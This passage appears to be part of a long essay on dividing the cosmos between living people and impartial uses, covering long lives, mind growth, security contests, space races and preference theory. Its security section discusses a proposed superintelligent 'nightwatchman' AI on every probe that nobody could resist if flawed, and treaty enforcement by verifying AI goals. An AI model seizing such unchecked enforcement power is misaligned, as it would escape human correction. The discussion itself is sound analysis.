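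A small number of people with unlimited wants need not be a serious problem. Alexander notes that there are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy. If everyone alive received an equal part of the 0.01 per cent reserve, those billionaires would together hold less than a millionth of it, however much more they wanted. They would also need other people for some of their plans, since 3,000 people can't settle a galaxy alone. Alexander adds, though, that they might use their own descendants or people they had designed.

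The result would be very different if the division rewarded those who want the most. The 400 or so richest Americans own 4.1 per cent of their country's household wealth. If Americans divided their part of the cosmos in proportion to wealth, this group would get a share of it 410 times as large as the 0.01 per cent that policy C reserves for all humans. Selling claims to space could concentrate ownership further. A first-come, first-served rule would favour whoever had the most rockets, and SpaceX has launched more than 80 per cent of the mass sent into orbit worldwide each year since 2023.

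## Philosophical arguments about very long lives and enhanced minds

Billionaires, lottery winners and people who answer surveys expect to die within a few decades, with much the same brain they have now. Advanced AI could change both. Someone who lived indefinitely and kept enlarging their mind might come to want far more than anyone wants today, and a share of the cosmos that seemed generous at first could come to seem small. But living longer and enlarging one's mind require very different amounts of resources.

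### What a long life costs

Bostrom estimated in 2003 that one star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second. Arbital's estimate for a human-scale mind is 10¹⁶ operations a second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 operations per synapse per second. On these figures, one star could run 10²⁶ such minds at once, ten times the minimum Arbital gives. If the star were like the Sun, each mind would use about 4 watts.

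Everyone now alive could live this way on about 33 gigawatts, roughly the output of thirty large power stations. The estimate is very rough, and according to Arbital, 100 operations a second would probably not be enough to imitate a synapse. But even if each mind needed a million times as much computing, one star could power 10²⁰ such minds.

A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years. If people could store all that energy, it would run one mind at 4 watts for about 10³⁶ years, though nobody knows whether the store, or even ordinary matter, would last that long. Running the same mind for a million years would take only as much energy as 1,700 people now use in one year. Someone who wanted to keep a biological body and today's average energy use of 2.4 kilowatts would need 600 times as much, which is still a tiny part of a star's output.

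Accidents would probably end most lives long before the energy ran out. At the yearly risk of death that Bostrom assumes for a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 years on average. Digital people could live much longer by keeping backups. Suppose each backup has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year, and its owner replaces any that fail. If the failures are independent, twelve backups reduce the yearly chance of losing them all to 10⁻³⁶. But a war could destroy all twelve at once, and more energy wouldn't prevent that.

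### Years as a linear want

Living any ordinary number of years therefore takes few resources, but some people may want as many years as possible. A critic of *AI 2040* argued in 2026 that a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and so can sustain a life about a thousand times as long. People who own one galaxy would then die a thousand times sooner than people who own a thousand. The critic compares the one-galaxy owners to poor people in rich countries today, who rarely starve but still die from homelessness or treatable illnesses.

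On the figures above, the poorer owners would live for about 10⁴⁷ years and the richer ones for about 10⁵⁰. How much the poorer owners lose depends on what the extra years are worth to them. The same is true of the compromise, in which each person's share of the 0.01 per cent would last about 2 × 10⁴³ years, while an equal share of everything would last 10,000 times as long. The table shows what fraction of the longer life's value the shorter life provides.

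| What extra years are worth | Value of the shorter life |
|---|---|
| Each year is worth 0.1% less than the one before | Almost 100% |
| Each tenfold increase, starting from 80 years, adds the same amount | 91% |
| Every year is worth the same | 0.01% |

The person in the first row is only slightly impatient, yet 5,000 years would give them more than 99 per cent of what they could ever want. The person in the last row would gamble their whole share on a tiny chance of the longer life, even if losing meant dying immediately, a bet hardly anyone would take today.

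People can also want endless years without wanting them all at once. In *Continuous Improvement* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes wanting to live one more day, and expecting to want one more again tomorrow. Someone like this would find the 0.01 per cent share ample when they agreed to it, and would want more only when it was about to run out, 10⁴³ years later. They would then regret the deal, but they could threaten only their neighbours, because the expansion of space would long ago have carried other groups of galaxies out of reach. People who think far ahead and already care about those last years are a greater problem for the compromise, because they have a reason to refuse the deal at the start.

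### Whether anyone would want to live so long

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that living forever would be unbearable for creatures like us. The title comes from a Karel Čapek play about a woman who has lived for 342 years by taking an elixir of life. Everything now bores her, so she stops taking the elixir and dies. In Williams's terms, she has run out of categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a novel. She may still have conditional desires, such as wanting painkillers, but these matter only if she is going to live anyway.

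In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) reply that three hundred years seems far too short for everyone's projects to run out. Fischer had earlier distinguished self-exhausting pleasures, which people don't care to repeat, from repeatable ones such as good food, music and sex, which stay attractive if people space them out. They quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who still loved water after drinking it for 62 years. They also suggest that Williams's supporters may be picturing life as a library with a fixed number of books, although people keep writing new ones.

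Other replies appeal to projects that may never end. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, and suggests that she would probably never finish or tire of it. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin give the example of curing diseases, since new ones keep appearing. These examples are less convincing in a future where superintelligent AI cures each disease and answers each scientific question long before a human could. Repeatable pleasures, such as eating a good dinner, don't have this weakness, because an AI cannot enjoy them on a person's behalf.

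The compromise can work whether or not people eventually get bored, because a small share is enough in both cases if they stay roughly the size they are. If Williams is right, a few centuries at 4 watts will satisfy people completely. If Fischer is right, they may want good meals and music for ever, but one star could provide these for about 10³³ years even at today's rate of energy use.

### Whether interesting lives need growing minds

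In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a "solved world" in which no practical task requires human effort and human nature is "fully malleable". According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art to appreciate. But Bostrom suggests that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one they drank a century earlier. A life that had stopped developing might resemble a kaleidoscope, which keeps making new patterns by the same rules.

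In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom adds pleasure, the contemplation of beauty, and "artificial purpose", which people get by setting themselves goals with rules about how to reach them. Golfers already do this when they use a club instead of carrying the ball to the hole. None of these goods obviously requires much energy, but Bostrom also says that some people surely have unlimited appetites.

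Hammerton (2024), in a review titled *Deep Utopia*, objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh such pleasures against a loss of meaning. The criticism is fair, but if someone's life lacked meaning because AI did everything better, owning another billion stars would not restore it. The loss might therefore make people unhappy with the future without making them want a larger share of it.

Competition could make people want more. Alexander worries that sport would become pointless if everyone had a robot body, since the richest player could buy the best one and win. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) lists being first in a contest among the things that even unlimited technology can't give everyone. Leagues could restrict bodies, as motor racing restricts engines. People who wanted larger minds to outthink their rivals might find it much harder to agree on a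 limit.

Yudkowsky gives a reason for growth that doesn't depend on rivals. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), he argues that learning is fun but leaves less fun to be had. The first Rubik's Cube someone solves teaches them deep ideas, and the next one teaches them much less. Larger minds learn faster, so they exhaust old problems sooner, but they can also understand new kinds of problem. Humans, for example, have far more ways to enjoy themselves than chimpanzees do. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind of any fixed size would still have interesting things to do when it could no longer bear to stay that size. He also suspects that it would have to grow to make sense of all its memories.

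A mind that forgot would need fewer resources than one that kept growing. A memory of 150 bits has more possible states than there are seconds in 10³⁶ years, so even a very small mind could last that long without repeating itself exactly. Most of those states would be uninteresting, but a person who forgot old novels could enjoy them again. One reader of *Complex Novelty* complained that Yudkowsky had too little respect for the simple pleasure of doing things without learning from them. If the reader is right, growth is one preference among many, and plenty of people could be happy without it.

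### How fast growth uses up a share

People who do want to grow could use up a star quickly. In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky notes that people get used to improvements and tend to notice changes in percentage terms, so they may keep demanding a life that is perhaps 2 per cent better every year. If the value of a life rises with the cube of the mind's size, the resources a person uses must grow tenfold every 350 years. All the atoms in the observable universe would then last one person about 28,000 years.

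The table applies this to the shares discussed earlier, assuming stars like the Sun and 4 watts for a human-scale mind. Growth stops when the mind needs the full output of its owner's stars.

| Yearly demand | One star each | 0.01% of the cosmos | An equal part of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mind 2% larger | 3,020 years | 3,880 years | 4,350 years |
| A life 2% better, if value rises with the cube of size | 9,070 years | 11,640 years | 13,040 years |

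No share can satisfy this want for long. But 10,000 times as many stars would allow only about 470 more years of growth in the first row and 1,400 in the second. Someone who accepts the compromise therefore loses only about a tenth of what they want if they care about how long they can keep growing, but 99.99 per cent if they care about the final size of their mind.

The speed of light makes the largest minds less attractive than these figures suggest. If 24 million stars were as far apart as those near the Sun, a signal would take about 2,500 years to cross them, so a mind spread over all of them could hardly have a thought that used every part. People who want a single, quick-thinking mind would have little use for most of a galaxy, unless they could move its matter closer together.

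The result also depends on how the value of a life increases with the size of the mind. *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky 2002) is an early version of these ideas. In it, Yudkowsky guessed that the supply of fun grows exponentially with intelligence, but admitted that he couldn't prove it. Suppose that adding one human brain's worth of computing to a mind doubles the supply. The mind then needs one extra brain's worth every 35 years to have 2 per cent more fun a year. After 5 billion years, it would be about 140 million times its original size, but would use only about 570 megawatts, less than a large power station produces. This may be too optimistic, because the supply of fun isn't the same as the fun anyone has. But it shows that a want can grow exponentially while the resources needed to satisfy it grow linearly.

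### Speed and the impartial view

A person could also use more energy by thinking faster. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could run thousands, and perhaps millions, of times faster than human brains. The resources needed would at first rise almost in proportion to the speed, and then more steeply as hardware approached its limits.

A mind running at a million times human speed on 4 megawatts would experience a million years in every calendar year. It would get the same amount of experience from a fixed store of energy as a slow mind would, but sooner. If a million times human speed is close to the limit, the desire to think faster is satiable. Everyone now alive could think that fast on less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's output.

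Shulman and Bostrom point out that speeding up a mind benefits someone who already exists, so it matters even on a person-affecting view. A living person could become a super-beneficiary by becoming digital, which could reduce the conflict at the centre of the compromise. On the total view, a happy year is worth the same whether it goes to a new mind or to someone born in 1990. If enhanced people got as much well-being from each star as the best new minds did, the impartial side would lose nothing by satisfying their desire for endless happy years.

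They would probably fall short of that, at least if they wanted to remain recognisably human. Shulman and Bostrom note that people who altered their minds radically enough to be as happy as possible might lose their identity, or features of human nature they value. They also point out that much of the human brain does work that seems to add little to awareness, such as processing detailed images.

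The most efficient size of mind for producing well-being is also unknown. If well-being grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, the most efficient use of a star is to run vast numbers of tiny minds, and enlarging a human mind would waste resources. If well-being grows faster, a few giant minds would be best, and a living person might become one of them. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best size turned out to be that of a human mind.

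### Editing desires

People who could enlarge their minds could presumably also change what they want. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a digital man called Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. He has let software give him new passions at random intervals, including earlier ones for advanced mathematics and comic opera. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. Chace, discussing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, explains that people like Peer could abolish boredom but not "boringness", because carving table legs would still be a dull way to live even if it fascinated the carver.

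Desires could be changed so that satisfying them takes even fewer resources. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds that want only for at least fourteen stars to exist, or for somebody to press a certain red button once. If living people chose desires like these, the compromise would need almost no resources. Most people would probably not want to change themselves that much. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* counts boredom among the qualities that minds should not lose. It suggests a partial edit, in which minds never tire of breathing or of caring about others but still seek novelty in between.

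People whose preferences cause the most trouble have the least reason to edit them. Someone who wants to own a thousand galaxies can see that they would stop pursuing them after the edit, which is a bad result by their current preferences. Editing appeals more to people who mainly want to feel satisfied or who dislike their own craving for more, but they may have been willing to accept a small share anyway.

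Some people might even edit their desires so that they want more. If the division gave more to people who needed more to be content, everyone would have a reason to acquire expensive tastes beforehand. Equal shares would remove that incentive.

A more serious worry is that somebody else will edit a person's preferences. Making people content with one star each would take far fewer resources than giving them 24 million each, and both policies might leave them reporting the same satisfaction. Shulman and Bostrom defend designing new minds to consent on the grounds that there are often no natural preferences to replace. That argument can't justify editing living people, who already have preferences.

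One safeguard would be to let people edit only their own desires and keep their full share of resources whatever they came to want, so that nobody else would gain directly from making them easier to please. This would be better than just asking people afterwards whether they were glad of the edit, since a successful edit would ensure that they said yes.

### Present and enhanced preferences

Even if nobody interferes, people who live for millions of years will change. In the LessWrong post *Book review: Deep Utopia*, one reader of Bostrom's book expects to feel very differently about having a purpose after that long. Williams thought such changes would make a very long life undesirable, because its later part would serve desires the person doesn't have now. 1000-Word Philosophy describes the reply that toddlers have good reasons to grow up, even though they will become adults who care about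 things no toddler would consider.

The comparison is reassuring about long life, but it raises a problem for the compromise. Nobody would let a toddler trade their adult self's inheritance for a lifetime supply of sweets. Living people who give up 99.99 per cent of the cosmos because they can't think of a use for it may be making a similar trade on behalf of their enhanced selves.

If we count enhanced preferences instead, we have to decide which ones to count. Suppose that Clara could begin either by enlarging her talent for mathematics, which would leave her wanting an ever larger mind, or by learning to enjoy quiet attention, which would leave her content with 4 watts. Either way, she would become wiser and be glad of the path she took. So there are two answers to what Clara would want if she were wiser. Her present wishes may not settle which is correct, and she might reasonably refuse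 both changes.

Alexander retells a story from *Deep Utopia* about a refusal of this kind. A rich man leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of his space heater, and the trustees use the money to make it intelligent. It eventually becomes superintelligent, and a character asks whether the trustees should have stopped if the heater had asked, early on, to remain a heater. If so, people who want to stay as they are have a claim to do so. Dividing resources according to what superintelligent versions of them would want could then give them enormous resources they have no use for.

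A large margin reduces the need to choose between present and enhanced preferences. One star each could support a mind 10²⁶ times human scale, and the 0.01 per cent share could support one 24 million times larger still, so the compromise allows for almost any enhanced preference that has a limit. It can't satisfy an enhanced self whose wants have no limit, but that self's claim to the reserve may be weaker. The reserve exists for people now alive, and a mind the size of a galaxy that shares few of Clara's memories or concerns may no longer be Clara. On a person-affecting view, it would then be a new being with no special claim to her share.

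## Strategic models of security as a demand without limit

People with modest wants may still demand a vast share of the cosmos, because their safety can depend on how strong they are compared with their rivals. Someone who wants only a long life on 4 watts still has to protect that supply. If a neighbour controls a thousand galaxies and might one day take that person's star, the person would want a few more stars for defence, even if they added nothing to the person's comfort. A larger universe doesn't help, because it makes the rivals stronger too.

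### A contest over the reserve

Economists often model conflict with a formula for each side's chance of winning. Suppose that a defender has resources a, an attacker has resources b, and each unit of the defender's resources counts for as much as m units of the attacker's. The defender's chance of keeping its share is then

ma/(ma + b).

Policy C gives living people 0.01 per cent of the cosmos. If the holders of the other 99.99 per cent attacked together, b would be 9,999 times a. For a 99 per cent chance of holding out, ma must be 99 times b, so m must be 99 × 9,999, or about one million. The table gives the results for other values of m.

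| Defender's advantage (m) | Chance of keeping a 0.01% share | Share needed for a 99% chance | Share needed for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The top row shows how fear can make a satiable preference behave like a linear one. When m is 1, the chance of keeping a share equals the share itself. People who would be almost fully content with a secure 0.01 per cent would double their prospects by getting 0.02 per cent, and double them again by getting 0.04 per cent.

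The advantage needed depends heavily on who fights alongside whom. If each of the 8.2 billion living people had to defend an equal part of the reserve alone against everyone else, it would be about 8 × 10¹⁵. If living people defended themselves together, and the other 99.99 per cent belonged to 9,999 separate owners of whom only one attacked, it would be 99.

Long lives make the problem harder. Someone who faces a contest every thousand years, with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each one, has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years. Raising that 37 per cent to 99 per cent would take an advantage of about 100 million to one.

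### The security dilemma

If living people ask for more to feel safe, they make the other side less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It can arise even if neither side wants to attack, because each side can see how strong the other is but can't be sure what the other will want later.

Suppose that both sides have the same defensive advantage, m. They can both have a 99 per cent chance of holding out only if m is at least 99, and at exactly 99 they must split the cosmos equally. If m is 10, each side would need 91 per cent of everything, which is impossible. If m is 1,000, any division that gives each side at least 9 per cent works. A very unequal division like policy C is therefore one of the hardest to make safe. To reach 9 per cent, living people would need 900 times as much as policy C gives them, and the impartial side would lose almost a tenth of everything it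 values.

Living people could let happy digital minds run on the extra stars, on condition that people could take back the power in an emergency. This would preserve most of the impartial value in peacetime. But those minds would live under permanent threat of losing that power, and the other side would still count the stars as part of living people's strength.

The sides could also keep their shares fixed and spend a larger part of them on arms. If both sides double their spending, their chances of winning stay the same and both are poorer. A side that expects to fall behind also has a reason to fight now, because its chances will be worse later. Living people might be in this position if digital minds were multiplying quickly.

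### Races that consume the prize

Rivals may also compete for stars that nobody owns yet. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled such a race to predict how settlers would behave after a wave of settlement had been spreading for a long time. In the model, probes land at stars, build up colonies and launch more probes. Hanson assumes that whoever reaches a star first keeps it, because he thinks property rights would be very hard to enforce against probes travelling at a large fraction of light speed.

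At the front of the wave, only the fastest strategy survives. Suppose a typical colony launches 1,000 probes and 500 reach new stars. Descendants that launched earlier or aimed farther would lose more probes, but they could still keep up their numbers, so they would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until each colony at the front produces only one new colony on average and the other 999 probes are lost on the way.

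This outcome can arise even if nobody wants it at the start. Colonies that stop to build something lasting fall behind, and others take the stars ahead. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling to ash but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The waste therefore falls on resources that support rapid growth, and a slower group could follow and put the rest to better use. But a group moving at less than 79 per cent of the leaders' speed would cover less than half the volume of space that they do.

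Sandberg doubts that fast settlement would waste much. If most probes fly straight to distant galaxies, selection has few generations in which to act. Reaching the speed limit that dust imposes also takes very little energy compared with what the probes would gain. But Sandberg describes an exception that matters for security, in which two rivals have both reached the speed limit. Neither can then overtake the other, and each may keep launching extra probes as "lottery tickets".

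Below that limit, the group with more resources can win everywhere, as long as it can see what its rival is doing, because it can answer every probe with a faster one. A group with 0.01 per cent of the resources would win nothing. Its best chance might be to launch before technology matures, but that would alarm everyone else.

Hanson's model leaves out agreements between colonies, which he lists among the matters that need more work. In a later chapter on the same subject, Hanson (2008) writes that the outcome depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

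### A temporary lead that becomes permanent

Someone could win the race without leaving the Solar System. In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize unowned resources there and become permanently stronger than everyone else. The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so the leader could outgrow its rivals without attacking them.

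Suppose two rivals each use half the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and one then captures a thousandth of the Sun's output. That rival would then have about 2 million times as much energy as the other. The weaker rival would need a defensive advantage of about 200 million for a 99 per cent chance of holding out.

Growth alone doesn't make a lead permanent. If two rivals' industries both double every six months, the one that starts two years earlier will be 16 times as large as the other while both are growing. If each may use only half of the Solar System, and both keep to that limit, the late starter fills its half two years after the leader and the gap closes. If each keeps whatever it reaches first, the leader ends up with about 94 per cent of the Solar System.

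MacAskill therefore suggests restricting such seizures, for example by requiring many countries to approve them. The restrictions might take effect only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. They could also be temporary. Intelsat, an international project which built the first global satellite communications network, started under interim agreements. Its members began negotiating permanent terms after five years, and these came into force four years later. MacAskill says the interim start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

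Limits on industry are easier to check than limits on software, because power stations and mines are visible and slow to build. But rules about space could come too late, after one country or coalition has become powerful enough to ignore them. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill expects that very rapid progress in AI would probably leave one country or coalition far more powerful than all the others, even if it began with only a small lead.

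### Attack and defence between stars

In the contest model, living people have little hope unless m is enormous, which it might be over interstellar distances. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, Sandberg says that distance protects people because an attack takes a long time to arrive and its targets can move. On the largest scales, the expansion of space eventually carries rivals out of each other's reach. In the paper on space races, Sandberg adds that a defender with advanced technology could destroy its own resources to keep them from an invader. An invader who wanted those resources would then lose the resources it used in the attack and gain nothing.

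These arguments apply more strongly to owners of distant galaxies than to people who stay near the Earth. Sandberg thinks that defence is weak in Earth orbit, where everything is close together, and that hostile groups would find it hard to share a solar system. If living people kept the Solar System but let others launch probes from it, the stronger side's machinery would be nearby. A safer deal would require that machinery to be removed after the launch. A threat to destroy one's own resources is also less credible from people who live among them.

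Some attackers might not want resources. Sandberg imagines a civilisation that cares only about preventing suffering and believes its neighbours are causing it. That civilisation would get what it wanted by destroying its neighbours' resources.

Although a strong defence could keep small shares safe after resources are divided, it could also give everyone more reason to fight over the division, because the result could be permanent. According to Forethought, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a way to overcome them, but a similar advantage could last for ever once there was nothing important left to invent.

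There may also be attacks that no defence can stop. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of false vacuum decay, a speculative event in which a bubble expanding at the speed of light would destroy every particle it reached. Nobody knows whether it is physically possible to cause this. If it is, m is zero for this danger, and the risk grows with the number of settlements that could cause it. If each settlement has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ever doing so, the total risk is one in a million with a thousand settlements and 63 per cent with a billion.

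Torres, writing in the magazine Nautilus, uses evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that settling the universe could make human annihilation more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this "Hobbesian picture" largely flawed, referring to Thomas Hobbes's idea that people without a common ruler live in a war of all against all. The reply agrees that strategy should account for the risk of vast suffering, but warns that too much scepticism could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. On Ord's figures, a delay does little harm, so the serious danger is that it becomes permanent.

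Sandberg says in the interview that even vacuum decay would be a local problem on the largest scales, because the bubble could never catch galaxies moving away fast enough. This would protect some of the impartial side's galaxies, but it wouldn't protect living people if the bubble started nearby.

### Agreements that bind

Most rivals would gain from a treaty that limited arms and banned racing, if each could trust the others to keep it. Forethought describes how advanced AI could make such a treaty binding. Two countries would give all their military and police AI systems the goal of upholding it. They would also keep copies of an original system in many places and use them to check that later versions kept the same goal. Each country would have to verify that the other had done this, which would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work inside. MacAskill claims only that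 it should be possible in principle.

Distance makes promises harder to enforce. Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, agrees to run hedonium, while Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl. From far away, computers running hedonium may look much the same as computers running copies of Earl. Even if Earl could tell the difference, news that Andy was cheating would take about 2 million years to reach him, and Andy would have benefited from Earl's hedonium all that time.

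A side that values expansion for its own sake also has little to gain from a treaty. Forethought worries that racing could favour "locust" values, whose holders want only to acquire and consume resources. Others would have to stop such groups from becoming powerful, since a truce would deny these groups the only thing they want.

### An enforcer on every probe

Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System be required to carry a superintelligent AI called a nightwatchman, so that enforcement would travel with the settlers. The proposal builds on an idea from a supplement to *AI 2040*. The AI is named after Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends people against attack.

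The nightwatchman would always be stronger than anyone else in its colony. It would monitor heavy industry and new AI systems, enforce rules against wasteful racing, and stop any outgoing probe that didn't carry a nightwatchman. Its code would forbid people to seize others' property, endanger the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale, but they could otherwise govern themselves as they liked. Earl and Andy could ask their nightwatchmen to check and enforce their contract. If the system worked, someone with one star would be as safe as someone with a galaxy.

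However, nobody could resist a nightwatchman that went wrong. Forethought points out that identical nightwatchmen would all have the same flaws, whereas using many designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, using a single design means a 1 per cent chance that enforcement fails everywhere. With 100 independent designs, enforcement is practically certain not to fail everywhere, but there is a 63 per cent chance that it fails somewhere. The mixture is therefore safer if failures stay local, but not if one rogue settlement could destroy everything.

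The code could also contain bad rules, which might last forever if it were hard to change. Making it easier to change might let the wrong people rewrite it. Forethought expects that nightwatchmen might have to monitor every large industrial facility. It would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. Sandberg similarly worries about any system powerful enough to prevent humanity from destroying itself. If the system's values were even subtly bad, most of the value of the future might be lost.

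An enforcer may also need ever more power. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar peacekeeper for the Earth. It would have to audit or prevent rival AI systems, and keep improving itself so that countries could safely build more capable ones. In the contest model, an enforcer with 1 per cent of a star system's resources would need roughly a 10,000-fold advantage to have a 99 per cent chance of winning against everyone else there. A much smaller advantage would be enough if it stopped rivals before they armed, but this would require closer surveillance.

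Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had separated the galaxies, since a disaster in one could no longer spread to the others. The nightwatchmen would then no longer prevent suffering within each galaxy or protect living people from anyone stronger in the same galaxy.

### When a limited share is enough

Whether security is satiable depends partly on what the rivals want. Suppose a rival wants the reserve only for its resources, and loses whatever it spends on an attack. In the contest model, no attack is worthwhile if the amount living people spend on defence, multiplied by m, is at least as large as the reserve. If m is 20, they need to spend only a twentieth of the reserve, however large the rival is. If policy C leaves people 99 per cent satisfied, as assumed earlier, spending this much would barely reduce their satisfaction.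 It might not deter a rival that already has a large force for other purposes, because using that force might take few extra resources.

A rival that would give up anything to be rid of living people is much more dangerous. Living people would again need an advantage of about one million, unless something limited the force the rival could use. If a treaty or an enforcer kept the rival's forces down to a millionth of all resources, and living people spent 1 per cent of their share on defence, the two forces would be equal and an advantage of 99 would be enough.

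The danger also has to shrink with time, because even a small constant risk makes disaster almost certain eventually. But if the risk is 0.5 per cent in the first thousand years and halves every thousand years after that, the total never exceeds 1 per cent. Growing distances or better enforcement might reduce the risk in this way.

Extra stars would not protect living people from attacks that have no defence. They would instead need the right to inspect what others build, or a say in the rules that the enforcers follow, and they would have to secure one of these before the first probes left.

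## Theory and surveys on wishes about the rest of the cosmos

People who are rich and safe may still have wishes about the 99.99 per cent of the cosmos that they don't own, and giving them more stars does not help satisfy those wishes. Some may want the rest of the cosmos to stay untouched or to contain no suffering, others may want it to honour their god, and others may object to digital minds living there.

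### What a veto would take

Someone who wants more galaxies has to buy them or fight for them, and takes only the ones they get, while someone who wants every galaxy to stay empty needs only the power to forbid settlement. They could use that power without giving up any of their own stars, years or safety, and it could reduce the impartial side's 99.99 per cent to nothing. If everyone had a veto, a single objector would be enough. If each of the 8.2 billion people alive independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of using it, the chance that at least one of them would is 99.97 per cent.

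Some wishes are much easier to accommodate than others. The impartial side would give up very little by accepting a ban on suffering, since a galaxy of happy minds would contain none. Believers in rival gods are harder to satisfy together, and Forethought points out that they may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

A ban on digital minds would still allow people to settle the stars, but on the total view it would lose almost all the possible value. Bostrom estimated that each star could support ten billion biological humans or 10²⁵ digital minds. If each life counts equally, the ban would leave one part in a million billion of the possible value.

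If someone wants galaxies left untouched, the impartial side gets nothing, unless that person mainly cares about the view. Even if ships left today at almost the speed of light, Andromeda would look the same from Earth for another 5 million years. About nine tenths of the reachable galaxies are so far away that no sign of settlement there could ever reach Earth, so people who only want an unspoiled sky could let others settle all of those.

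Some people already want to give such wishes legal force, at least near Earth. A proposal in the University of Waikato's *Outer Space Conference Book of Abstracts* would extend Ecuador's constitutional rights of nature to ecosystems beyond Earth.

### Whether such wishes should count

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that external preferences, which are about what other people do or get, should not count. He thought that counting them gives some people more than an equal say. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that he contrasted them with personal preferences, which are about what a person does or gets themselves.

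Dworkin imagines a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 people want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins 60 to 50, but only because the swimmers' wishes count once for themselves and again through their admirers. Contempt, in contrast, makes a despised person's wishes count for less. By the same reasoning, a wish for somebody else's galaxy to stay empty should carry no weight against the wishes of those who would live in it.

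The economist John Harsanyi excluded fewer preferences. In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, a 1982 collection edited by Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams, he rejected antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. Utilitarians want to satisfy other people's preferences out of goodwill, he argued, and goodwill towards one person cannot require helping that person to hurt another. This would exclude a wish to keep digital minds from existing out of envy that they would be happier than humans, but not a sincere love of wilderness. The economist Ng, building on Harsanyi's work, argues that social evaluation should ignore concern for others, kind or malicious, unless it affects the welfare of the person who has it. Distress that people actually felt about distant digital minds would still count under his approach.

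A wish for a galaxy to stay empty would rarely count for enough to keep it empty. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses a case from Williams in which a prejudiced majority dislikes even knowing that a small minority is present. If the majority is large enough, adding up everyone's satisfaction favours removing the minority. R. M. Hare replied that such cases are fantasy, but Chang points out that for any strength of feeling, some ratio of bigots to victims would be enough to favour removal. With digital minds, the ratio is reversed, because a single star could power more than a million billion of them for each living person. But before these minds exist, they have no preferences to add up and no votes.

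That weakness also makes Dworkin's rule risky for people with impartial values. A utilitarian's wish for distant strangers to be happy is an external preference too, and so is the wish that nobody torture them. If the rule excludes both wishes, and the strangers don't exist yet, only personal wants count. A collector who wants ten thousand galaxies would then have a stronger claim than either the utilitarian or the lover of wilderness.

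The utilitarian can answer that the strangers' happiness matters whether or not anybody wants it, but the lover of wilderness can say the same about untouched nature. To settle this disagreement with a rule for excluding preferences, one would first have to decide which of them is right about what has value.

### Two people and two galaxies

Even if external preferences count, it can be impossible to respect them consistently. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that two modest principles can conflict. The first is that each person should decide some private matters alone, such as whether to sleep on their back or their belly, even if a "nosey" majority disagrees. The second is the Pareto principle, that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too. The standard illustration, discussed in Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty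 of Social Choice*, is a dispute over who should read a scandalous novel, but the same conflict can arise over galaxies.

Suppose Ines and Tom each own a galaxy that can be empty or full of digital minds. Ines wants both galaxies empty. If only one is full, she would rather it were hers, because she would treat the minds better than Tom would. Tom wants both full. If only one is full, he would also rather it were hers, because he thinks digital neighbours would cure her prejudice.

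| Outcome | Ines's ranking | Tom's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Both empty | 1st | 4th |
| Only Ines's full | 2nd | 2nd |
| Only Tom's full | 3rd | 3rd |
| Both full | 4th | 1st |

Ines prefers her galaxy empty whatever Tom does, and Tom prefers his full whatever Ines does. If each decides for their own galaxy, only Tom's will be full, although both would prefer that only Ines's be full. Society can't choose that outcome, because Ines has a right to keep her galaxy empty and would use it. Both galaxies would then be empty, but Tom has a right to fill his, so again only Tom's would be full, which both rank third.

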